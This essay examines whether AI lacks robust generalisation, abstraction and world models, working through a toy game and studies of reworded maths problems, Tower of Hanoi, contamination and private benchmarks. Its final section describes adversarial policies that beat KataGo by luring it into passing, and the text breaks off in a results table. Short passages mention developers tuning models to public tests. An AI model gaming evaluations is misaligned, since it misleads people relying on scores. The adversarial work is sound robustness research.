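# Robust generalisation, abstraction and world models: abilities said to be missing from AI's "country of geniuses"

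## The "country of geniuses" and the three abilities said to be missing from it

The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" describes future artificial intelligence (AI) as millions of fast copies of one system that is more capable than the best human experts in most fields. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, introduced it in October 2024. Critics reply that today's systems lack three abilities. Robust generalisation means coping with situations unlike the training data. Abstraction means finding the general rule behind particular cases. A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, including in response to one's own actions.

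### Amodei's picture

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described what life could look like if AI went well. He disliked the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and wrote "powerful AI" instead. He expected it to be similar in form to today's language models, and he defined it by six properties.

The AI that Amodei describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems, write very good novels and produce difficult software from scratch. It has every channel a remote worker has (text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard, internet) and can use them to order materials or direct experiments. It completes tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it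 can then run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups given extra training for particular jobs. Amodei thought this AI could arrive as early as 2026, a date that Fast Company (2024) reported that October.

In January 2026, Amodei published a sequel about the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised on the 26th. He repeated the six properties almost word for word and asked readers to imagine a literal country of 50 million such people appearing around 2027. He expected it soon because, he wrote, AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill with more computing power and more training tasks. He wrote that if the trend holds, which he did not call certain, AI will surpass people at essentially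 everything within a few years.

The complaint about missing abilities appears most plainly in a short notice of this second essay, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, on the website of a journal devoted to artificial general intelligence. Its writer reduces the six properties to five and treats them as a checklist. The writer judges that the use of digital tools is well in progress and that superhuman speed is real in some domains, though not in real-time learning, while expert-level breadth, long autonomous work and the coordination of many copies still face significant obstacles. The writer then objects that Amodei "does not mention, e.g., robust generalization, abstraction, and world models".

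This is correct as a remark about the list, but not quite fair. The six properties describe what the system accomplishes, and the three abilities are things it might need to accomplish it. Amodei defines intelligence, in a footnote to the first essay, as a general problem-solving capability that applies across diverse domains and includes learning and planning. A system that broke down outside its training data would not meet that definition. So the disagreement is more about whether present training methods supply what the country would need than about what it would need.

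### How companies train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large adjustable mathematical function, that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. The training software compares this forecast with the token that actually follows and nudges the network's internal numbers, its weights, so as to reduce

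L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. L is small when the model gave high probability to what came next. No term in the formula refers to cups, chess pieces or planets. If the network comes to represent such things, it does so because the representation lowers L.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of data for a new task. For instance, training on sample conversations turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of texts to imitate. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a person or a program grades them, and training makes the kind of attempt that scored well more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this way to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a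 computer can easily check an answer or run a test. A reasoning model's training data therefore includes its own graded attempts as well as text written by people.

### A key and a door

A small game can make the three abilities precise. A player starts in a room with a key on the floor and a locked door that leads to the exit. The player can move up, down, left or right, picks up the key by stepping onto it, and opens the door by walking into it while holding the key. A program learns the game from a thousand levels, all of which have a red key to the left of the start and the door to the right.

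Call the source of these levels P, the training distribution: the range of cases that the program learned from, and how often each occurs. Let f be the rule that the program has learned, which turns a situation x into a move; let y be the right move, and let ℓ be the penalty, 0 for a right move and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error under P, and under some different distribution Q, is then

R_P(f) = E_P ℓ(f(x), y)  and  R_Q(f) = E_Q ℓ(f(x), y),

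where E stands for the average over cases from the distribution named. An ordinary test uses fresh levels from P and so estimates R_P. Out-of-distribution generalisation is a low R_Q where Q differs systematically from P, and "robust" adds the demand that the error stay low for a whole family of such Qs.

How much can be inferred about R_Q from R_P depends on how much P and Q overlap. If no case is more than W times as frequent under Q as under P, then R_Q(f) ≤ W · R_P(f). For example, a program that errs once in a thousand moves under P errs at most once in a hundred under Q if Q makes cases at most ten times as common. But if Q contains cases that P never produces, no finite W exists and the inequality gives no guarantee. In the game, "go left, then go right" and "fetch the key, then go to the door" both solve all thousand levels, so the data cannot distinguish them. Which rule the learner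 adopts depends on its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when the data leave several open. "Go left, then go right" is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on familiar cases for reasons that fail on others. A single level with the key on the right is enough to show that it fails.

People who argue about generalisation often have different changes in mind, and a system can survive one and fail another:

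- **New wording** presents the same problem in other dress: the key is blue, or the instruction reads "unlock the way out" where it used to read "open the door".
- **New combinations** join familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Suppose that the program had met red keys in stone rooms and blue keys in wooden ones; the test puts a blue key in a stone room.
- **Greater length** calls for the same steps more often, as in a level with twenty locked doors in a row.
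- **New rules** change what is right. Perhaps doors now open only for a player who has put the key down.

A program that had properly learned the old rule would pass levels that were reworded, recombined or lengthened, because the rule still holds in them. If the rule changes, the program has to discover the new one by trying, because nothing in the thousand levels could have revealed it. The fair measure is then sample efficiency, meaning how little experience the program needs to reach a given level of skill.

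Abstraction, in the same notation, is a map φ from situations to shorter descriptions. It should give two situations the same description if and only if the difference between them doesn't affect the task. A good φ for the game drops the colour of the walls and keeps whether the player holds the key. If φ keeps the wall colour, the program treats every repainted room as new. If it drops the key's colour, the program fails on the first level where red keys open only red doors. Which details matter depends on the task, and a learner has to work them out from examples that seldom label them.

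The idea of a world model is older than AI research. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* traces it to a 1943 book by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and test hypotheses on it before acting. A creature without one could only react, flinching from pain and reaching for food. In lrytas.lt's *Artėja DI revoliucija* (2026), the computer scientists Yunzhu Li and Manling Li explain that an AI system with a world model first estimates the current state of its surroundings, then predicts how a given action would change that state. The "world" can be as small as a warehouse or a computer game.

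Formally, a world model has a set S of states, a map e from observations to states, and a transition function T that takes a state and an action and returns the next state (or, where chance plays a part, a probability for each possible next state). A state consists of the facts that suffice to determine what can happen next. In the game these are the player's position p and whether the player holds the key, k = 1 or k = 0. If the level has 25 squares, there are at most 50 states. The function T moves the player by one square in most cases, switches k from 0 to 1 on the key's square, and treats the door as a special case:

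T((p, 0), walk into door) = (p, 0)  
T((p, 1), walk into door) = (doorway, 1)

A program with this T can plan without moving. It applies T to different imagined sequences of actions and picks one that ends at the exit. If the screen shows only the squares next to the player, a single observation does not determine the state, and e has to use everything the player has seen and done so far.

### A term that means several things

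People use "world model" much more loosely than this definition. In AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026), Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, calls it one of the most overloaded terms in AI. In the same article, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, calls it a buzzword and says he means something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". CNIL's *From language models to world models*, an overview from the French data-protection authority, reports that the name covers a wide variety of systems, many specialised for one domain or type of simulation.

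Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, puts the worry most sharply, warning that "world model" has become a symbol for whatever present AI systems lack and that the industry may use it as a label for every gap between them and AGI. Her comments come from *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese version of an English article that it lists as "Could a new approach to AI finally deliver artificial general intelligence?". The original is probably by Daniel Cossins in New Scientist, since MIT News cites him as the source of a remark by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum that also ends the Chinese text. The remark complicates the term further, because Tenenbaum thinks it is a misconception that the brain holds a single world model and says that people run many different ones depending on context, task and goal.

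If Mitchell is right, saying that a system "has no world model" explains nothing until somebody specifies which states and transitions it gets wrong. It also matters whether the model is supposed to be implicit or a separate component. A network that learns only to predict the next move in written records of the key game might come to track p and k internally, because doing so improves its predictions. Such a world model is implicit. No engineer put it there, and researchers have to look for it, either by testing behaviour or with a probe, a small predictor that learns to read a given fact (say, whether the player holds the key) from the network's internal activity. Alternatively, engineers can build T as a separate component and connect a planner to it. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, as 蒋 describes it, uses this second design. It learned to predict the video game Minecraft from recordings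 of people playing, then improved its play by practising inside its own predictions.

The choice between the two designs divides the industry. Quanta Magazine, writing when LeCun was still at Meta, described Google DeepMind and OpenAI as betting that a world model will form by itself inside a network trained on enough video, simulation and other non-text data. LeCun thinks a world model requires an entirely new architecture.

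### How the three depend on each other

A world model needs abstraction because a state is already a description that leaves out most of the picture. With ten wall colours and ten key colours, the game's 50 states become up to 5,000 different pictures, and a program that had to learn T picture by picture would need far more experience than one that had learned to ignore these colours. LeCun builds on this point. Ponce explains in *Are World Models set to transform AI?* that the models LeCun has in mind predict causes and effects in an abstract space instead of redrawing the whole scene.

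φ also depends on T, because φ can safely merge two situations only if each action leads to the same next description and the same payoff from both. A learner therefore needs some grasp of the consequences of actions before it can tell which details to discard.

Generalisation draws on both abstraction and a world model. A program with the right states and the right T can handle twenty doors by applying T more often. Small errors add up, though. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step forecast is entirely right about 90% of the time and a hundred-step forecast only about 37%. When a rule about doors changes, the program needs less new experience, because it can correct what T predicts at doors and keep the rest. But φ and T are learned from P, and they help in a new level only if they hold there too. A world model that is accurate for the thousand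 training levels may be useless in the next one, so a good score on familiar cases is weak evidence of any of the three abilities.

### Why the country would need them

Amodei's hopes rest on research, which deals with cases that nobody has yet recorded. In biology, he imagines a virtual scientist rather than a tool for analysing data. It would design and run experiments, by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do, and invent new methods of measurement. The outcomes of new experiments are not in any training set, so in the notation above, Q contains cases that P does not, and low error under P does not guarantee low error on them. To choose between two experiments, the virtual scientist would also have to predict roughly what each would show, which is what a world model is for.

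One of Amodei's own examples shows why abstraction matters. CRISPR, now a technique for editing genes, was known from the 1980s as part of the bacterial immune system, and by his account it took another 25 years for people to realise that they could turn it into a general tool. The relevant fact was already in the literature, but someone had to see that a peculiarity of microbes could serve as a programmable cutter. Amodei takes the delay as evidence that more intelligence would speed up discovery, but it is equally evidence that this intelligence has to include abstraction.

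The country would not need perfect foresight, because it could try things and learn from the results, as human scientists do. In programming or mathematics, a trial takes seconds of computing, so a learner with little insight can compensate by making more attempts. It cannot do so where trials are slow, and Amodei lists the speed of the outside world among the limits on powerful AI: cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months and human trials years. Sample efficiency matters most in these fields. Having many copies also helps less than one might expect, because copies of one model share its weights and therefore its shortcuts. A thousand copies checking a result may all make the same mistake, whereas human experts with different training would at least make different ones. Separate fine-tuning for groups of copies, which Amodei mentions, would reduce the problem but would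 not remove the shortcuts that all the groups inherited.

### Who doubts it, and Amodei's answer

Several prominent AI researchers share the critics' doubts, with different emphases. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that current models generalise dramatically worse than people. Yann LeCun (2026) defines intelligence in his lecture slides as the ability to solve new problems with little or no training. In a 2022 position paper, quoted in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, he suggested that people act well in unfamiliar situations because they learn world models. François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of puzzles for testing AI, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, regardless of the skills it already has. The blogger philvanallen reports in *Lack of world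 modeling means LLMs will not get to AGI* that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects more capable systems to combine language models with world models and explicit knowledge. Mitchell (2023) wrote in *AI’s challenge of understanding the world* that AI systems seem to lack the rich internal models, based on causes and not just correlations, that people use to plan in new situations. She had not changed her mind by August 2026, when she discussed why AI does not reason as humans do in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

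It is harder to establish how widely other researchers agree. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the question was about AGI as a whole, not any of the three abilities, and respondents answered it before any of the 2026 models existed. Publication counts offer weaker evidence of the same view. Scientific American reports that Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland found a surge, starting around 2021, in papers on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

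Amodei interprets the record differently. In his second essay, he recalls that early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and that many people thought such faults were inherent in the technology. He writes that nearly all such weaknesses disappeared quickly, often within months, because companies collect tasks that expose a weakness and train the next model on them. He grants that AI models have different strengths and weaknesses from people, but thinks they are advancing evenly enough that the unevenness won't matter in the end.

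History supports him on known faults. But his remedy works only if somebody notices the gap and can collect examples of it, which is easy for fingers and impossible by definition for the unrecorded cases of research. For the country of geniuses to follow from his argument, training on many known gaps must also shrink the ones that nobody has found yet. The easiest way to test this is to take a problem that a model solves, change something that should make no difference, and see whether the model still solves it.

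## School problems reworded and puzzles made longer

Arithmetic problems for schoolchildren suit such tests because nobody disputes the answers and it is easy to say which changes should make no difference. Suppose Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? If all the children share the same parents, his sisters are Alice and her M sisters, so the answer is M + 1, regardless of N.

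### Alice and her brother

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave this problem to dozens of language models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. They used four versions with small numbers and asked each one at least 30 times, with and without an instruction to think carefully. GPT-4 answered each version 60 times. It was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother, a difference too large to be due to chance.

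GPT-4 was right 48% of the time over all four versions, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4o 59%, but these averages combine versions that the models solved reliably with versions they hardly ever solved. Most other models stayed below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer.

The study attributes the swings to the numbers, but the two versions on which GPT-4's results differed so much also differ in word order, because one mentions the brothers first and the other the sisters. This makes the cause of the failure less certain, but it is still a failure, since the order is as irrelevant as the numbers.

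To test whether the models could handle family relations and small sums at all, the researchers kept the first sentence and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M) and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models that had failed the original did well on all three, and the swings mostly disappeared. The last question is the most informative because it needs the same sum as the original. The models could count Alice among the girls but often did not count her among her brother's sisters.

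The first version of the study, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), had "complete reasoning breakdown" in its title. The journal version describes the failures more mildly, as deficits, partly because reasoning models had since appeared and did better. To reduce the risk that these newer models had already seen the problem, Nezhurina and her colleagues tested them on variants. One variant replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends, and adds that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and with nobody outside the group. Some results appear below, beside the same models' scores on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. The "distilled" models are smaller ones that learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

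| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 90% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 8B | 89% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen 32B | 94% | 0.3% |

The models in the first and last rows both began as versions of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion weights and differ mainly in their later training, yet one solved the friends problem in 70% of trials and the other almost never. So the weakness does not follow from the architecture, and a model's score on competition mathematics is a poor guide to whether it has the weakness. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% on the variants, and their scores varied only slightly on most of them. On a harder one, about overlapping circles of colleagues, o1-preview's score still ranged from under 60% to over 80% when a single number changed.

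The journal published the study in January 2026, but the newest OpenAI model in it is o3-mini, from January 2025. The scores are therefore out of date, though the experiment on leaked test questions is less so.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a few weeks after the researchers had published the Alice problem. It solved all four versions almost perfectly, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on an unpublished variant in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is seven, because Bob is also her brother. The researchers suspected that the published problem was in the training data. To test whether training on the problem could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that almost always failed, on many copies of the original problem with different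 numbers. Its score rose from near 0% to near 100% on most versions of the original, but it still did poorly on the variant with both Alice and Bob.

That bears on Amodei's expectation that companies can train weaknesses away, though it does not prove what happened to Claude. Here, drilling models on one template closed a known gap but not a closely related one. The same study also contains evidence in his favour. Models that had learned from a modest number of worked solutions to unrelated problems did better on the Alice variants than ordinary language models, so general practice in reasoning transferred at least in part.

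### Changed numbers and small kiwis

Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that one family of riddles is a narrow basis for a verdict. *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, altered many problems at once. The researchers started from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 test sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models on these sets.

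The gap between the best and worst scores across the sets was more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on the typical altered set, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the originals had leaked into training data. They also propose a broader explanation, that the models imitate solutions they have seen and do not reason formally.

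Luck could account for the reported gaps between question sets. If a model has an 85% chance of getting any question right, the standard deviation of its score over 100 questions is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 points. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 16 points by chance alone, which is at least as large as the reported gaps. This is an upper limit, because luck explains less if the model is certain to get some questions right and others wrong. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov, calls for basic statistics in this field and uses GSM-Symbolic as its cautionary example.

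Luck is a less likely explanation for why 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than on the average altered version. But the 25 results are not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the average altered version, nearly every model would have scored higher on them without having seen any in training. The stronger models showed little difference to explain, with GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B losing almost nothing when names and numbers changed. Nezhurina and colleagues make the same point when they compare GSM-Symbolic with the much larger swings in their own results.

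Mirzadeh's group also made questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs 6 + 25 = $31. Another clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to 6 + 7.5 + 10.5 = $24. One more takes 25% off any bill above $10, which leaves $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and the drops grew larger. The added clauses make the question harder for anyone, so the decline by itself is weak evidence that the models don't reason.

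The study's most famous result came from adding clauses that don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185. Every model in the study lost accuracy on problems with such clauses, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini lost the most, dropping by more than 65%. Most of the models did not recover the lost accuracy even when shown eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers and no irrelevant clause.

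*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones in the same style. Accuracy on these questions fell about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5, which is made by a different company from Opus, then checked whether each added clause was irrelevant and accepted only 117. One rejected clause was a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which a careful reader would take into account. On the 117 accepted questions, accuracy fell by at most two points, too little to distinguish from no change.

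This is good evidence that many such questions are ambiguous, so part of the original drop probably came from the questions. Even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed once the ambiguous ones were removed. However, with 117 questions and a model that gets 95% right, the margin of error is around four points either way, so the test would have missed a small weakness. The filter also has a built-in bias. If language models share a tendency to treat stray details as significant, GPT-5.5 will label those details relevant, and the filter will remove the questions that expose the tendency. When Opus did the filtering, it kept 36% of the questions, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the drop still vanished, but Opus is also a language model and may share the tendency.

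The dispute is now about whether it is reasonable to subtract the small kiwis. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* argues that doing so is a reasonable guess about the questioner's intentions, because there would otherwise be no reason to mention their size. But teachers include such details in school exams to catch pupils out. Giving all 945 questions to a class of schoolchildren would tell us more than testing another language model. Whatever the children's results, the broad claim made in 2024, that irrelevant clauses expose a general inability to reason, no longer fits the best models.

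### Towers that grow

Another way to alter a problem is to keep its rules and make it longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), also from Apple, does this with four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The other three puzzles involve swapping the positions of checkers, restacking blocks and getting a group of people across a river in a small boat.

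The number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi grows very quickly. Before the largest disc can move, the other n − 1 discs have to be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to end up on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, three discs take 7 moves, seven take 127, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The rule for choosing the next move is the same for any number of discs.

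Shojaee and colleagues compared pairs of closely related models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, in which one model writes out its reasoning and the other doesn't. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* puts Claude's accuracy at a little under 80% with seven discs and practically zero with eight. Marcus saw the result as confirming his argument, made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within their training distribution but tend to break down outside it.

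The best-known reply is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which was written by the language model Claude Opus, according to its human author. It argues that the experiment confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. A model that has to list every move may reach its output limit before it finishes, and the scoring program counts this as a failure to reason. The reply also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution.

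In its plainest form, the first objection, that the models ran out of room, can't account for a collapse at eight discs. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, the solution for eight discs takes about 2,600, and reasoning models at that time could produce tens of thousands. They would run out of room only at about twelve or thirteen discs, or somewhat earlier if they rehearsed the whole list before answering.

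Careless slips can't account for the drop either. If a model gets each move right with the same probability q, independently of the others, it solves n discs with probability q raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. Going from seven discs to eight roughly doubles the number of moves, so the success rate should be roughly squared, falling from just under 80% to about 60%. The observed rate for eight discs was close to zero. Either the model made more errors per move as the list grew, or it stopped carrying out the procedure in full, though it may still have known how the list continued. The *Comment* favours something like the second explanation, since it credits the models with some awareness of their limits.

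Marcus quotes a reply from Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author of both Apple studies, that the researchers had also given the models the solution algorithm and performance did not improve. This counts against the view that the models merely failed to discover the method. It does little against the other explanation, that models abandon long lists, because they would do so with or without the algorithm.

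One could ask a model for a program instead of a list of moves. A few lines of code express the rule for every n, which is the abstraction the puzzle is about. Marcus grants that language models can sometimes write such code, though not reliably, but he notes that libraries of Hanoi solvers are freely available on the web. The puzzle is so famous that a model that writes the program may be recalling it. Failing to type out 255 moves doesn't show that a model lacks the rule either, so the Tower of Hanoi reveals little about abstraction.

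The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. In the river puzzle, pairs of people have to cross without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, there is no solution, so no model should get a zero for failing to find one. However, Shojaee and colleagues also report failures with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, by a model that handled the 31 moves of a five-disc tower almost perfectly. They suspect the model had few examples to imitate because larger river puzzles are rare on the web. I would not put much weight on familiarity alone, since the river puzzle also requires more search: several moves are legal at each point, and most of them don't lead to a solution.

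Marcus raises the objection that many people also fail with eight discs. He replies that this is why people invented computers, and that a machine worthy of the name AGI should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. That is a sensible engineering standard, but it doesn't address whether the models understand the rule. If people who understand the rule lose track after a hundred moves, then a language model that loses track may understand it too. Amodei's imagined geniuses would also have computers and could run the program. The collapse at eight discs is therefore good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long procedures without tools, but weak evidence about whether they understood the rule, and it doesn't limit what the models of late 2026 can do.

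### Small models with a known training set

All these disputes are hard to settle because outsiders do not know what is in a commercial model's training data. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training small language models from scratch on data they had made themselves. A "chain of thought" is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer.

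Their artificial world contains strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet, so that LAMP becomes YNZC. The other moves every letter one position along and brings the last to the front, so that LAMP becomes PLAM. A task chains such operations together, and the model has to write out each intermediate string. Because the researchers chose every training example, they could change one thing at a time:

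- **Task:** they tested chains of operations that the model had not met in that combination, as well as unfamiliar letters.
- **Length:** a model that had trained on strings of four letters received shorter or longer ones, or had to perform a different number of steps.
- **Format:** they inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the prompt.

The models were essentially perfect on familiar tasks. On new combinations of operations they almost never got the whole chain right. They also failed on new lengths, partly because they tended to pad or trim their output to the length used in training. Sometimes a model reached the right answer through the wrong steps, which is possible because the two operations give the same result in either order (LAMP becomes CYNZ whichever comes first). Fine-tuning on a small number of examples of a new task quickly restored performance, much as it did for Llama on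 the Alice problem.

The study shows that a model can produce fluent intermediate steps and still fail to generalise, and here leaked questions or ambiguous wording cannot be the reason. The implications for large models are less clear. If a network is trained only on four-letter strings, nothing in its data shows that length can vary, and the rule "always write four letters" fits perfectly. Commercial models are trained on texts and procedures of every length, which favours more general rules. Zhao's experiment shows what this kind of network learns from narrow training data, but how far broader data would change the result is still unknown.

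### Private questions

Leaked questions can make a model look more general than it is. Companies train on text from the web, so a test posted online may enter the training data along with its answers. Private tests are the obvious remedy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, announced version 4.2 of its main index, which gives more weight to tests that model developers cannot see, "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

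Version 5 followed on 28 October. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, questions that are private or have hidden answers now carry 60% of the weight in the final score. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download, grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights. Among models already available for download, the best score was 32, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. One of the two models at 32 was GLM-5.3, which had led the open-weight models with Kimi K3 in Artificial Analysis's version 4.3 results in September, ahead of a sister model that scored 42.

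IT之家 concludes that the new index has removed the gains developers had made by optimising for public questions. This may be partly true, but the results for single tests do not fit it well. If private questions had exposed weak generalisation, the gaps should have been widest on the private tests. The starkest gaps IT之家 reports are instead on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 68%, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* does not mark either test as private. With two other unmarked tests, they make up exactly the 40% of the index's weight that is not private. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is in the private 60%, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%.

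Several other things changed at the same time. The new index contains more long tasks in which a model uses tools, and half of the HLE-Diamond questions test knowledge, which a larger model may simply have more of. Scoring also became stricter. In FrontierCode, a program that fails one essential check scores zero, and such rules magnify small differences. With ten independent checks, a model that passes each one 95% of the time succeeds on 60% of tasks, while a model that passes each one 90% of the time succeeds on only 35%. Scores also depend on how much computing a model uses. Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, nearly twice the gap between the leader and Kimi.

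A private test doesn't rule out preparation either. Developers can train on tasks of the same type without seeing the questions, and Sutskever suspects that companies choose training tasks with the tests in mind. To isolate the effect of leaked questions, researchers need new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. They tried this in 2024 with GSM1K, a private counterpart to GSM8K. Several families of models did worse on the new questions than on the public ones, which suggests that they had memorised some of the public test. The leading models of the time showed little difference.

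## A superhuman Go program that amateurs beat

An opponent that looks for cases where a system fails is a harsher test than a set of fresh questions. Researchers have tried this most thoroughly with the board game Go. Leaked answers cannot inflate the results there, because the program under attack produced its own training data by playing against itself.

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points ("eyes") that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

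### How KataGo plays

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo, a program that combines a neural network with search. For a position s, the network gives each possible move a a probability P(s, a) and estimates the chance of winning. The search then explores continuations step by step, and its size is measured in visits. In the form used by DeepMind's AlphaZero, on which KataGo builds, each step follows the move with the highest value of

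Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here N(s) is the number of visits to the position so far, N(s, a) is the number of those that continued with move a, Q(s, a) is the average estimated chance of winning across those continuations, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well in the search, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried.

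KataGo learns by playing itself, without human games. Training then adjusts its network so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates of winning come closer to the actual results. The improved network makes later searches stronger.

People had good reasons to think that such programs had mastered Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*). Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo played like a weak professional without search. When it searched with 512 visits per move, they put it more than 600 rating points above the best human player, a lead that corresponds to winning about 97% of games. In theory, too, idealised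 forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### An opponent trained against one program

Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller network to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker began with random weights. It could run KataGo's network on positions and use the output, but it had no access to the weights. It was trained only on its own moves, and when its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it to later versions and then increased the amount of search KataGo used.

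Their first attacker exploited passing. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the attacker lured KataGo, playing without search, into passing while it was behind under the strict scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers added a rule that prevented such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% as much computing as they estimated for KataGo's own training. It found a different weakness, which also worked against KataGo without the patch:

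| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
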